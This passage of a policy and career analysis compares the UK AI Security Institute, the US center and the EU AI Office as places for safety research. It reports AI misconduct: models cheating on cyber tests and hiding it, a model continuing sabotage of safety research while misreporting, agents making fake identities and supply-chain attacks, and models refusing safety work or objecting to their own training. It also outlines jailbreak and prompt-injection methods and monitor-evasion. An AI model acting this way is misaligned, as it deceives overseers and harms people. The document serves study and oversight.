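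This kind of control works quickly. The administration kept two of the world's most capable models from users for weeks, which neither AISI nor the US center has the authority to do. If a researcher at the center could persuade the White House that a model was dangerous, the White House might act faster than any regulator could. But CNBC does not connect the June block to any finding by the center. Informal pressure also gives researchers no published standard to test against and no assurance that officials will treat the next model the same way. The administration can apply this pressure for reasons unrelated to safety, and can apply it to researchers, as AISI found in September.

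### The EU AI Office

Of the three bodies, only the EU AI Office has most of the powers in the table. The AI Act gives them to the European Commission, which exercises them through the Office. The strictest rules are for models with "systemic risk", whose abilities could cause serious harm across the EU. Under Article 51, any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is presumed to have systemic risk. Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents to the Office and protect it from theft.

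If the Office doubts that a company is complying, it can proceed in steps:

1. Under Article 91 it can demand the documents that the Act requires companies to keep, plus any other information it needs to check compliance.
2. Under Article 92 it can evaluate the model itself, either because that information was insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk. It can ask for access through the company's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code.
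3. Under Article 93 it can request that the company comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a company that refuses access, gives misleading information or ignores a measure under Article 93. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20bn could be fined up to €600m. The €15m maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500m.

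The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to ensure that models already on the market in August 2025 comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act, mainly to postpone its rules on high-risk uses such as recruitment. The proposal would also make the Office responsible for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, but would not change the powers described here.

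Four months is too short to show how well these powers work. The Commission took about two years to fine the social network X under another EU law, the Digital Services Act, and frontier labs release several models in that time. Companies may still comply sooner to avoid an investigation, so the number of fines will be a poor measure of the Office's influence.

The bigger problem for a safety researcher is timing, because Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a company puts a model on the market. According to the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, developers of the riskiest models should manage risks throughout a model's life, so lawyers can argue about how early the Office may step in. But the Act does not require a company to hand over each model for testing before release. AISI has no legal power, yet it regularly tests models before release.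 For research on unreleased models, this voluntary access may be more useful than a legal right to access them later.

A recall power is also of little use for open-weight models, because a company can't get a model back once people have downloaded it. Only a power that applies before release could prevent harm from these models, which is why Metreweli wants her proposal to cover them too.

Researchers can contribute to the Office's work without joining its staff. The Act sets up a scientific panel of independent experts who can alert the Office to a systemic risk, and the Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out evaluations. Someone who values legal access but doesn't want a career in enforcement could do this work alongside a research job elsewhere.

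### Should a researcher prefer a body with powers?

ControlAI wants AISI to become an independent regulator that can set and enforce safety standards for frontier models. In *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, the Tony Blair Institute also argues that AISI should be independent of ministers, but says that making it a regulator would threaten its status as a trusted technical body.

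The worry about trust is reasonable. At present, an engineer at a lab can tell AISI about a weakness and get help fixing it. If AISI could fine the lab, that conversation might become evidence, and the lab's lawyers would want to approve it first. The lab would have a reason to share only what the law required. AISI would gain a legal right to access the model but might lose the informal explanations that help its researchers understand what they are testing.

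A regulator also has to be able to defend its decisions in court. That favours repeatable tests with clear thresholds, such as how often a model helps with a particular cyber attack. An order based on early evidence that a model might be hiding its aims is much harder to justify. Researchers who study deception or control could have their work pushed aside for tests that support a legal case, and some would spend much of their time preparing files and answering objections.

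Starting from the invented numbers in the earlier comparison, suppose that legal powers raise the institute's chance of access from 0.6 to 0.9 and the chance that someone acts on a result from 0.3 to 0.4. The value doubles from 0.126 to 0.252, so the researcher gains as long as enforcement takes up less than half of their research time. This calculation undervalues enforcement, which can reduce risk in its own right, and overestimates access if labs become less open.

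Advocates of legal powers can also point out that AISI had cooperated with the labs for almost three years and still lost access in September, within days of a request from the White House. The argument from trust depends on labs being the ones who decide whether to share, and that is no longer entirely true.

In his October speech, Narayan recalled that Parliament had passed laws to protect children in mills, but that they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created a factory inspectorate, at first with only four inspectors. Narayan meant that laws need expert institutions behind them, and AISI's technical staff are a good start. But the inspectors could also enter a mill without the owner's permission, while AISI has to wait for labs to give it access.

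One body doesn't need to hold all five powers. Rights to information and to models would help researchers most, without making them enforcers. The conflict with labs comes mainly from setting binding standards and blocking releases. Britain could give the first two powers to AISI and the others to a separate regulator, much as the United States separates crash investigation from airline regulation. Labs would still worry that AISI might pass on what they told it, so the law would have to specify what the regulator could use. Most safety researchers should prefer such an AISI to the present one. Today the AI Office has both rights but also has to do enforcement, while AISI has neither the rights nor the enforcement work. Someone who wants to do alignment or control research would probably still be better off at AISI, while the Office would suit someone who wants to turn established tests into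 legal obligations.

Legal powers would also change the value of working at a lab. A safety team that had been asking for a test could get it much more easily if the law required it. But the company would then have to hire someone to run the test anyway, so whoever took the job would make less difference.

Incident reporting laws could make some lab jobs more valuable, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. One of OpenAI's agents got into Australia's Medicare portal, and it took months for anyone to detect and disclose this. In Muncaster's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026), Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks used this example to argue that mandatory reporting will achieve little unless organisations monitor their agents in real time. Her employer sells security software, so she has an interest in saying this, but she is right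 that a reporting law depends on good monitoring. When the agents belong to a lab, its own staff have to build and run much of that monitoring.

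## Access to models

AISI and the US center cannot compel a lab to share a model, so their researchers rely on the access that labs agree to give them. This access can range from the public chat interface to records of how a company trained its newest model. Whether an institute is a good place to work therefore depends on which experiments a researcher wants to run.

### Levels of access

| Level | What the researcher gets | Research that needs it |
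|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The released product, with all its safeguards | Looking for ways past the safeguards; studying effects on users |
| Early interface | A version of the product before release | Warning the developer or a government in time |
| Reduced safeguards | A version that rarely refuses | Measuring how far a model can help with cyber attacks or weapons |
| Visible reasoning | The text a model writes while working towards an answer | Detecting cheating and deception; designing monitors |
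| Weights | A copy of the model itself, to inspect or retrain | Interpretability; retraining a model to bring out hidden abilities |
| Training data and checkpoints | What the model learned from, and copies saved during training | Finding out how training produces bad behaviour |
| Internal models | Models that only the lab's staff use | Judging risks inside the lab, including from AI that does AI research |

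Safeguards interfere with many tests because a refusal hides what a model can do. Anthropic offers one of its strongest models in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as the same model, with more permissive safeguards for Mythos in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. A tester who asked Fable to plan a cyber attack would mostly learn how well Anthropic's filters work, and would need Mythos or something even less restricted to find out whether the model could plan one.

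Labs often show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning. The full text sometimes contains plans to cheat or statements that the model is probably being tested. Researchers who work on control also need the full text, since many monitoring schemes depend on reading it.

Checkpoints saved during training let a researcher see how a behaviour develops. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, worked with OpenAI on how models change during reinforcement learning. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that models increasingly favoured what their grader would reward over what users had asked for as training went on. A researcher with only the finished model could have found this preference, but could not have seen that training had strengthened it.

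A researcher can have a deeper kind of access without the shallower ones. For example, researchers who download an open-weight model have its weights, but they get them only after release and usually without the training data.

### What the institutes get

The US center made its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson told Axios that the two older partnerships were continuing under updated terms (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*).

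These agreements cover tests before and after release, along with joint research. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. Developers "frequently" hand over versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the center can test in classified settings.

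Few lab employees could check whether a model's advice on building a weapon is correct when that requires comparing it with facts the government keeps secret. But NIST did not mention weights or training data in the announcement, so a researcher should not count on having either.

AISI has had similar access. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI reported that it had worked with both institutes and had given outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the launch candidates. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. Early checkpoints help testers warn the company sooner, but one or two are too few to trace how a behaviour arose.

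Anthropic also let AISI test Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards it puts on models for general release. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers 43 runs of a single hacking exercise. AISI can also read at least some models' reasoning. Its staff did so in a study of cheating in cyber tests and found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning.

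AISI's agreement with Google DeepMind goes beyond testing new releases. In December 2025 the company announced a research memorandum under which it would share proprietary models, data and ideas with AISI, and the two would publish together. One planned topic was how to monitor a model's written reasoning. This is the most promising agreement for an alignment researcher, but "data and ideas" could mean anything from a few test results to a full set of checkpoints.

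Institute staff also see models from several competing companies. A safety researcher at Anthropic normally gets access to a Google or OpenAI model only after release, through the same interface as any customer. An institute is a better place to study whether a dangerous behaviour is specific to one company's training or common to all of them.

### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to AISI first. Business Matters' *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (2026) called this the first time the company had bypassed the institute before a release. Only US organisations could use the model, and Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to others. Anthropic had reason to be careful, because the US government had used export controls against its previous models in June.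 The Cabinet Office said only that AISI was still working closely with its industry partners, "including Anthropic".

AISI did test OpenAI's Astra that same week. But Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, described fears that American developers were becoming "protectionist".

Before releasing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI agents can do on their own, ten business days of access to the model with its reasoning visible (METR, 2026). So Anthropic had time to involve outside testers but did not include the British institute.

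On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico cited a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

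*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. The official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg on 25 September. Henry de Zoete, one of AISI's directors, publicly acknowledged that the institute had not had access to Anthropic's model.

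Politico took the withholding of Mythos 5.1 as a sign that Anthropic had agreed to the request. If that is right, the White House must have made the request before 1 September, more than three weeks before the public heard of it. AISI's test of Astra fits the official's account only if American agencies had already finished with that model, or if the policy was looser in practice than the official described.

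It is also unclear what happened with the models of 22 September. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. But neither company had confirmed this, and the request was for AISI to wait, which is different from a permanent ban.

On 11 October, 17 days after the request became public, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access "was restored" after those 17 days. By then, AISI had waited at least 40 days for Anthropic's strongest model, counting from the release of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic replaced Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5.2 after 69 days, so AISI lacked access for more than half the time that Mythos 5.1 was the company's newest Mythos model.

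*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that on 11 October American developers regained the administration's permission to give Britain early access to their models. They were not obliged to do so, and the story names no model that AISI had received since. Narayan told Parliament the next day that AISI still had access to unreleased models. Neither account establishes that AISI ever received Mythos 5.1, or that it now gets models as early as it did before September.

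The evidence is firmer that Anthropic and AISI kept working together on older models. On 23 October both published reports on Mythos 5, which AISI had tested before the dispute. A researcher with an offer from AISI could ask which models each lab has shared since 11 October, and how long before release it shared them.

During the episode, a team measuring the newest models' cyber abilities could go weeks without access to the models it studied, while a team developing better monitors could carry on with the models it already had. The request put American agencies first in line for access, so it probably improved the US center's bargaining position with the labs, to the disadvantage of its closest partner.

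### Models that never leave the lab

Even when labs cooperate fully, testers who get models shortly before release miss the ones that labs keep for themselves. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than any they had made public, and that employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

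Mills drew on more than two dozen sources, and other evidence supports them. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. In August the company had disclosed an unreleased "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic saw a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks and had no plans to release the model. The improvement was smaller than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos, so the gap between public and internal models was probably much narrower in August than Mills found in November.

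An agreement to test models before release may not cover a model that is never released. If labs keep their best models internal, an institute could test every public release and still miss the systems that write the lab's code and help to train their successors. Some of the gravest risks arise during internal use, since a misaligned model could sabotage safety research or escape before any customer had used it. An Anthropic spokesperson similarly told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

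The US center's tests of unreleased models show that labs will sometimes share more than a product about to launch. NIST did not say whether the developers planned to release those models or keep them internal, and only access to models kept internal would help with this problem.

Working at a lab is the surest way to study such models, but it does not guarantee access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company let some staff use a model trained to work on a problem for a long time. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and better monitoring, and then restored limited access. A safety researcher outside the group handling the problem could have lost access just when the model was most interesting to study.

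Anthropic also restricts internal use. Its *Risk Report* (2026) covers a review before staff may use a new model, monitoring of how they use it, and security around the weights. These precautions are sensible, but they mean that lab employees do not all have the same access. Applicants for lab jobs should ask whether the team they would join can use unreleased models, inspect their weights and run experiments on checkpoints.

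### Outside assessors who get further in

*Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR researchers employee-level access to internal systems in October 2026. A month later, OpenAI announced pilot projects with four outside assessors, which its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists as METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. None of the four is a government institute.

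Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models try to undermine the company's control over them. METR will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, with access to checkpoints and monitoring records. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site project to review how well the company's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. Depending on the project, assessors may also see source code and training data, and talk to the staff who did the work.

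Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged employee-level access, and many safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of that (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz approves of the choice of assessors but thinks the company is retreating from the pledge. Even so, the programme provides checkpoints, training data and monitoring records from a frontier run, which is far more than either state institute has announced.

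In exchange, the assessors accept limits on what they can publish. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR published its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster. As a result, readers can't check much of the argument.

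A state institute could have an advantage because its most important readers are ministers and officials, whom it could brief in private on evidence that a lab would never let it publish. But the labs would first have to share that evidence, and so far they have made their most open arrangements with non-profits and private firms.

These projects somewhat weaken the case for joining a lab, because researchers employed elsewhere can now do some work on training or internal use. They weaken the case for joining an institute more, because deep access for outsiders used to be one of the main things a government body might hope to offer. But the pilots last weeks or months, only a few people can take part, and OpenAI can decide not to repeat them.

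### Testing time and computing budgets

Researchers can do less with a model they receive ten days before release than with one they receive a month before. METR had ten business days to evaluate Mythos 5.1 and ran a small number of its own evaluations. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. This was a reasonable way to use a short period, but it made METR's judgement depend heavily on Anthropic's data.

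Testers have more time when a lab gives them an earlier version of a model. METR (2026) dated its observations on a snapshot of Mythos 5.2 to 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release on 9 November. However, a lab can keep training a model after the testers have finished, so the released model may behave differently.

Testers also have to decide how much computing power to use. An AI agent working on a task uses tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and testers usually stop it after a set number. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, found that stopping too early can make a model look much weaker than it is. The researchers ran models on the same tasks with token limits from small to very large and recorded how the success rate changed.

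Models solved about 8% of AISI's cyber tasks only when the budget reached 10 million tokens or more, and some tasks took up to 50 million. In a larger exercise, models had to break into a simulated network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, and none finished with less than 30 million tokens. A low token limit hurts performance most on long tasks. A task that takes a person a minute takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions.

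The token budget has a large effect on the headline results. AISI estimates a model's time horizon, which here means the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best recent models on cyber tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. AISI had earlier estimated that the horizon was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a sevenfold increase takes about 13 months, so testing with the smaller budget would have made the models look more than a year less advanced.

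Tests with low token budgets also understate how fast models are improving, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the previous year, the improvement trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A minister who saw only the low-budget results would underestimate both the present danger and how soon it will grow.

More computing power does not always help. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. The gains were largest where an agent could check its own work, for example by running code. AISI had already pointed out in March that if a budget is too high, the tester can end up paying for tokens without learning anything. But nobody knows in advance at what budget a new model will stop improving, and MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK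 institute warns* (2026) quotes AISI's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

The cost of a run depends on the model and on how much text it has to reread at each step. *Recent Frontier Models Scale Successfully with Massive Inference Budgets*, a second-hand summary and so a weak source, puts AISI's runs at about $10 on average and $60 at most, with a limit of 50 million tokens. At the average cost, trying 78 tasks ten times each would cost about $7,800, which even the US center could afford.

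Prices for the strongest models can be much higher. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists $8 per million tokens of input, and output costs five times as much. At the undiscounted input price, a run of 50 million tokens costs $400, and the 780 runs cost $312,000. If each task were a week's work and used a billion tokens, the total would be about $6.2m. AISI could pay that occasionally from its £66m, but it would take well over half of the US center's $10m. Labs avoid these prices because they run their own models at cost.

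Spending more on chips cannot make up for all the lost time. An agent's later steps depend on its earlier ones, so extra chips let a tester run more attempts at once but do not make a single long attempt much shorter. If an attempt takes two days, a tester with ten days has time for only about five rounds of testing, adjusting the agent's tools between rounds.

### Which research an institute can support

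Testing models for dangerous capabilities suits an institute best. Researchers need models with weak safeguards and enough time and computing power, but they rarely need weights or training data. AISI can compare several companies' models, and the US center can use classified information. Someone doing the same work at a lab gets earlier access to one company's models but could become less aware of the rest of the industry.

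Research on safeguards fits well too. A tester needs only the interface to look for a way past them, though it helps if the developer explains how the safeguards work. Research on designing better evaluations also fits, as AISI's work on computing budgets shows.

An institute's access is good enough for much of the basic research on control. Through an interface that shows the model's reasoning, a team can build a monitor, let one model try to get past it and measure how often the monitor catches it. The results may not carry over to the strongest internal models. Mills's sources said some of these models hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people watching them.

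Interpretability researchers at an institute can study open-weight models, which AISI found to be four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. That is close enough for developing methods, but checking a particular closed model for hidden aims requires that model's own weights. Alignment researchers can also test new training methods on open models, and theoretical work may not require a frontier model.

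An institute is a poor place to study how a lab's largest training runs produce misbehaviour, or how the lab's internal models act while doing the company's research. Researchers studying these questions need a job on the right team at a lab, or with one of the assessors that labs have given access.

The earlier comparison, which used invented numbers, assumed that a researcher at an institute has a 0.6 chance of getting the access they need, whatever the project. If the other numbers stay the same and both programmes survive, an institute job is worth more than the lab job, valued at 0.119, whenever that chance is above about 0.57. The institute job is worth 0.189 to an evaluator with a 0.9 chance of access, but only 0.021 to someone who wants to study frontier training runs and has a 0.1 chance of getting the checkpoints.

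## What institute researchers work on and what comes of it

*Our Research Agenda*, published by the AI Security Institute (AISI) in May 2025, names three ways the institute expects its findings to have an effect: officials learn what models can do, governments turn the findings into shared standards, and labs fix the faults they hear about. AISI can now point to examples of all three, though labs have mostly responded with patches, and what governments have produced so far is mostly plans.

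### The daily work

Most technical recruits join a team that studies one kind of risk, such as cyber attacks, crime, or AI systems that escape human control. The autonomous systems team, for example, studied whether a model could copy itself across the internet. It broke this down into smaller abilities and wrote 50 tasks to test them. In one task, a model has to do an ordinary job while secretly copying another model's weights, and a monitoring model checks for anything suspicious.

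Automated tasks are quick enough to run shortly before a release, but they often don't reveal a model's full capabilities. AISI therefore also pairs cyber specialists with AI specialists, who work with a model at length and record how much human help it needs to finish an attack.

The criminal misuse team wrote questions that a criminal might ask, such as how to embezzle money without alerting the auditors. It reworded each question many times, put them all to several models, and had another model mark every answer as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. This measures whether a model is willing to help, but not whether its advice would work. The team's tests in 2025 were also limited to single text questions, although a real criminal would keep asking.

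Evaluators also have to check that a model got its score without cheating. In July 2026, AISI checked five frontier models on its cyber tasks and found that all of them had cheated and few admitted it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). A recruit may therefore spend many hours reading transcripts of agents' actions or building software that finds the suspicious parts.

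### Inspect and the grants

Some of AISI's most widely used work is software. In April 2024 it released Inspect, a framework for testing AI models. Each test has three parts: a set of tasks, a "solver" that gives each task to the model and may give it tools, and a "scorer" that grades the result. Testers can switch models without rewriting the test, so two organisations can run the same test and compare scores. AISI later added dozens of ready-made evaluations and a toolkit for running agents in an isolated computer environment.

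METR switched from its own testing software to Inspect, which is good evidence that Inspect was better than what evaluators already had. Engineers who build such tools help many organisations at once, and their work remains useful even if AISI later loses access to models. But labs can also use these tools to measure progress on capabilities, so some of the benefit goes to their ordinary product work.

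AISI has also released optstop, which determines when to stop repeating a test. If a model succeeds about half the time, ten attempts give a standard error of about 16 percentage points, and a hundred reduce it to 5. If it succeeds 95% of the time, ten attempts give an error of only about 7 points. A tester with ten days and a limited budget therefore gains a lot by using more attempts on tests where the answer is still unclear.

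AISI's staff can influence outside research through grants. In February 2026 AISI announced the first 60 projects of the Alignment Project, a fund that had grown to £27m with contributions from partners, including about £5.6m from OpenAI. If the whole fund went to those 60 projects, the average grant would be £450,000, enough to pay a small academic team for a year or two. A researcher could have more effect by picking better projects for this money than by writing another paper, but that effect should be measured against what the next-best grant-maker would have picked. Some of the partners' money might have gone to alignment research anyway.

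### An experiment on persuasion

AISI's best-known social study appeared in *Science* in December 2025. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues at AISI and several universities ran three experiments with nearly 77,000 participants in Britain. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a chatbot that tried to change their minds, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers used 19 models and 707 political issues, and compared these participants with people who had no such conversation. They also checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims the chatbots made.

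In the experiments, tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people had feared would make AI persuasive, added less than one percentage point on average. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and the right instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. The most effective instruction was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The model tuned for maximum persuasion moved people's views by about 16 points, and nearly a third of its claims were inaccurate.

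The study is relevant to safety policy because special training made a small open model about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. Rules that apply only to the largest models would not cover the small one. The study's main weakness is that the researchers paid people to take part in conversations, which lasted about nine minutes. Few voters would give a political chatbot that much attention, so the effect on an election would probably be smaller.

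This kind of experiment also suits a government institute because universities, though free to publish the results, would struggle to pay for it. A lab could afford it but has little reason to publish a comparison of its competitors' models or show how well its own can mislead voters.

Other AISI research on voters was more reassuring. In an experiment with about 2,900 people, chatbots improved political knowledge about as much as internet search did. A minister who knew only the persuasion result might want to keep chatbots out of politics, which would deprive voters of a useful source of information.

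### How far open models are behind

AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones on cyber tasks by four to seven months. The researchers measured the gap by finding earlier closed models that performed about as well and comparing release dates. A gap in months is easier for officials to use than a score. If a closed model gains a dangerous ability today, they can expect anyone to be able to download a model with a similar ability in about half a year, without the safeguards that a company can put on its own service.

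Open models used to trail closed models by six to ten months and now trail them by four to seven, but that does not show that the gap in ability has narrowed. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. At that rate, a delay of six to ten months means that closed models could handle tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as open models could. With the later doubling time of 4.7 months, a delay of four to seven months means tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. Open models may therefore be as far behind in ability as before, and the delay may have shrunk only because models are improving faster.

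For defenders, however, the number of months matters more than the gap in ability. A hospital that needs half a year to replace an old computer system has less time than it did in 2025. The estimate covers only cyber tasks, and the delay may differ for biology or persuasion.

### Would a model sabotage safety research?

Labs increasingly use AI to do their research, including safety research. A model could quietly spoil an experiment to keep its successors from becoming easier to control. In late 2025 AISI tested whether frontier models would do this. The researchers placed each model in a simulated lab as a coding assistant, gave it safety research to help with, and used another model to play the people and computer systems around it. They varied the purpose of the research, how independently the model worked, and whether someone planned to replace it.

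They found no confirmed sabotage, but two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5, often refused to help. Sometimes the models objected to the direction of the research or to taking part in their own training. Refusal is much less dangerous than sabotage because the lab can see it, but it would still slow down safety research at a lab that relied on these models.

In April 2026, AISI published an update that covered four newer Claude models and added a harder test, in which the model took over work that had already begun to undermine the research. Again, no model started sabotage on its own. But Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and none for an early version of Opus 4.7. When Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its reasoning usually did not match what it reported.

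The two newest models almost never refused, so the problem AISI found in 2025 had largely gone. Anthropic may have fixed it because of AISI's tests, or because customers also dislike unnecessary refusals. The finding of no sabotage is only modest evidence that a model would be trustworthy inside a real lab. In the first study, the models could often distinguish tests from real use when asked to, and a model that suspects a test may behave better than usual.

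### An American assessment of DeepSeek

The US center's assessments usually aim instead to compare foreign models with American ones. Its September 2025 evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek shows the strengths and drawbacks of this approach. The center tested three DeepSeek models and several American ones on 19 benchmarks. For the security tests, it gave agents ordinary tasks and hid malicious instructions in the material they had to read. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents running on the American frontier models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and stole login details.

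The center also tried a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get past a model's safeguards. The same DeepSeek model then complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. A company choosing a model for an agent with access to its email should take these differences seriously.

But the center also counted how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the evaluation as proof of American superiority. The security tests can still be sound, but a researcher who wants to reduce risks from all frontier models has reason to check how much of the center's published work examines American ones.

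The British and American institutes jointly tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, in July 2026 and found that it trailed the leading American closed models on cyber tasks. A recruit who dislikes the national framing may find such joint work more attractive than the rest of the center's programme.

### What labs did with the findings

The best evidence of influence comes from the labs' own reports. In September 2025 OpenAI described how the US center had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on the user's behalf. The flaws looked harmless at first because other protections seemed to prevent anyone from exploiting them. The center's researchers then combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent through text it reads. In about half of their attempts, they could take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.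 OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

AISI worked on the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI says some led to engineering fixes, some to changes in how it enforced its policies, and some to further training of the filters that screen conversations.

In its own account, published the same month, Anthropic said that researchers from the two institutes had tested successive versions of its filters and found several ways past them. In some attacks, the researchers falsely claimed that a human had already reviewed the request, and in others they hid harmful text in a code. One "universal" jailbreak, which worked on many different harmful requests, led the company to restructure its safeguards instead of blocking that single attack, which is about as visible a result as a researcher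 outside the company can expect.

These accounts show that the fixes happened, but the companies chose which cases to publish and had an interest in showing that cooperation works. As with other commercially useful safety work, someone else might have found the same flaws a few weeks later. The earlier comparison used invented numbers for the institute, including a 0.3 chance that someone acts on a result and a counterfactual share of 0.7. For flaws in safeguards, 0.6 and 0.35 may be closer, which leaves the value at 0.126 because the changes cancel out.

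Researchers who discover a new kind of attack probably have a larger counterfactual effect. In February 2026 AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a technique that develops universal jailbreaks automatically. The program's only feedback is whether a filter flagged each attempt. This is little help when the filter flags everything, so the program starts with a scrambled version of the harmful request and gradually restores it. At each stage it looks for requests that the filter only just catches or misses, because they show whether a small change has made the attack stronger. The search sets off the filter many times, so a company can best defend itself by looking for suspicious patterns across many requests, which it would miss if it judged each conversation separately.

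Safeguards have improved while the AI Security Institute has been testing them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first and more than seven hours in the second, though they found one in every system they tested. The labs deserve much of the credit, since they designed and paid for the new filters, but repeated attacks by skilled outsiders helped them find what did not work.

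An institute's findings rarely stop a release. In the spring of 2026, AISI found a universal jailbreak for cyber misuse in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI changed its safeguards several times, but the version it gave AISI had a configuration problem, so AISI could not check whether the final safeguards worked. OpenAI released the model anyway. There is no clear public case of a lab delaying a release because an institute's tests went badly. Such a delay might remain secret, and a lab's own staff would be more likely to know about it.

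Some problems also persist after testers report them. AISI disclosed in 2026 that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people and organisations. The Jerusalem Post's *UK AI Security Institute catches OpenAI, Anthropic breaches in model tests* identified the models as Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, and reported that an agent had created fake online identities. Mythos 5 also attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. On 28 September AISI reported that a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, carried out such attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. This shows that testers may find a behaviour in one model too late to prevent it in the next. It is not evidence that OpenAI ignored the warning, because the company had probably finished most of Astra's training before it could learn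 from the incident.

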